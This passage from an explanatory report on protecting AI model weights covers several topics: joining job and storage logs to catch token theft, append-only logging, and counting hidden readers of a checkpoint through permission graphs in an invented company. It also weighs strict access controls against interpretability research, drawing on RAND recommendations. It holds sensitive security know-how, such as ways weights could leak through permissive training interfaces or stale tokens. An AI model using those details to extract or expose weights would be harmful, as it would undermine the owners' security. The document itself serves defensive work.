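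- The clocks of the two systems may disagree.
- The submitter may be innocent, because somebody else planted the code. The record should therefore include the image's digest, which leads back to the people who wrote and approved the code.

Putting the submitter's name in the credential is better. On AWS, a service that requests temporary credentials for a role can attach a source identity, which then appears in the logs of actions taken with those credentials. A broker like the one described above has the submitter's name and can set it as the source identity.

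The joined records also help detect token theft, which neither log would reveal alone. If the storage log shows a read from an address where the account had no job running, someone may be using a stolen token.

RAND asks companies to log sensitive interactions in a system that accepts new entries but doesn't allow edits. This matters particularly for the scheduler's records, because a cluster administrator who stole a checkpoint could otherwise delete the evidence. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that monitoring techniques from ordinary office networks may not work at the data rates inside a training cluster. Recording who opened which file is much easier than inspecting the data itself.

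Logs can't undo a theft, and a team that joins its records once a day would find out about a fast theft too late to stop it. Logging therefore works best with an egress limit.

### Finding readers who are on no list

At Security Level 2, RAND wants the security team to track which people, devices, services, roles and processes have access to what, and to remove permissions they no longer need. A company with thousands of permissions needs software to do this. Permission-analysis tools treat people, groups, accounts and files as points in a network and draw a link wherever one can act as another or read it. They then trace the links back from the checkpoint, as the first section described.

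In the invented company, the search starts with the weight-reading account and finds 12 researchers who may create workloads in its namespace, 4 administrators who may create pods in any namespace, and 3 engineers whose monitoring role includes the node proxy permission. E(o) is therefore 19. Nobody decided to give the administrators and engineers access to the weights, and a review of the checkpoint's access list would not reveal that they have it.

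Old permissions can also create unlisted readers. Google Cloud and Kubernetes both warn that a deleted user's permissions can remain in the cluster, where a new account with the same name would inherit them. Google Cloud also advises against an older type of service-account token stored in a secret, because it never expires. A former employee with a copy could keep reading whatever the account can read inside the cluster.

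These tools often cover one platform at a time. A tool that reads only Kubernetes permissions won't show that a service account can use a cloud role, and one that reads only cloud permissions won't show who can create pods. Neither is likely to count the 60 people who can change the training library. To get a realistic count of people with access, a company has to combine the results and add those who can gain access by changing code itself.

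Calculating E(o) is most useful before a permission change takes effect. If a proposed permission would raise E(o) from 19 to 120, the system can hold it until the checkpoint's owner agrees. A yearly review might not find a mistaken permission until months later.

### Do researchers need to run their own code on the weights?

Some of the stricter controls interfere with interpretability research, which is the most serious objection to them. Interpretability researchers study how a model works internally. They record activations (the numbers that pass between a model's layers), switch off parts of the model, examine individual weights and use the results to decide what to try next. RAND acknowledges that popular interpretability and debugging software satisfies none of its three permitted interfaces, because the software gives users full access to the weights.

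A researcher who tries 10 variations in a day could try only one if each required a 24-hour wait. Much of this research is meant to make AI systems safer, so a company that protects its weights this way could end up understanding its model less well.

Many researchers could work through reviewed functions instead of reading the weights directly. RAND suggests two such functions for fine-tuning. One accepts inputs to the model and returns the results of its final layer. The other accepts the corrections for that layer and passes them back through the model. With both, a researcher can train the model in many ways without holding its weights. But interfaces that are more useful for studying the inside of a model are also harder to keep from leaking its weights. RAND warns that if users can choose any loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) and see its value, an engineer could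 easily use it to extract the weights.

Researchers can also do much of their work on models that need less protection. Thiergart and colleagues keep lower-risk models outside the weight enclaves and allow quick, unreviewed experiments there, including experiments that AI models write and run. This suits methods that work on models of any size, but it doesn't help a researcher who wants to explain something that only the largest model does.

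Output limits are the most convincing reply because they remove the need to review each experiment. Interpretability results are usually small, such as a chart, a table or a short list of components. Under RAND's suggested quota of 1 gigabyte a month, a researcher could still export thousands of charts. For studies that produce more data, RAND proposes the isolated network, where the researcher works in a guarded room without phones or storage devices.

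The answer is less clear at Security Level 5. RAND expects some interpretability research to happen inside a completely isolated network. Thiergart and colleagues put it inside their weight enclaves, where researchers may run only tested and signed code and can't work interactively. They say it is an open question whether such workloads can feasibly be checked.

RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to model weights. Some argued that weights can't be secure unless a company cuts that number to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. At Security Levels 4 and 5, the measures that would reduce productivity the most were also the most controversial.

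There is little public evidence of what it costs to limit what a job can read. OpenAI said in August 2026 that meeting higher security standards in its research environments had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". SecurityWeek reported a two-week pause in one kind of training and a hold on the company's largest planned training run. OpenAI was responding to models with dangerous hacking skills and to the attack on Hugging Face, so most of the cost and delay probably had little to do with who could read checkpoints.

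For the invented company, the cheapest useful package is probably a separate identity for the 12 researchers, dedicated machines where they can run their own code, and a tight output limit. Code review would then concentrate on the shared library, the base image and the templates, where the other 59 people could plant malicious code. If only 3 of the 12 need to run arbitrary code, moving the other 9 to fixed training programs would leave 3 people who can run their own code on the weights.
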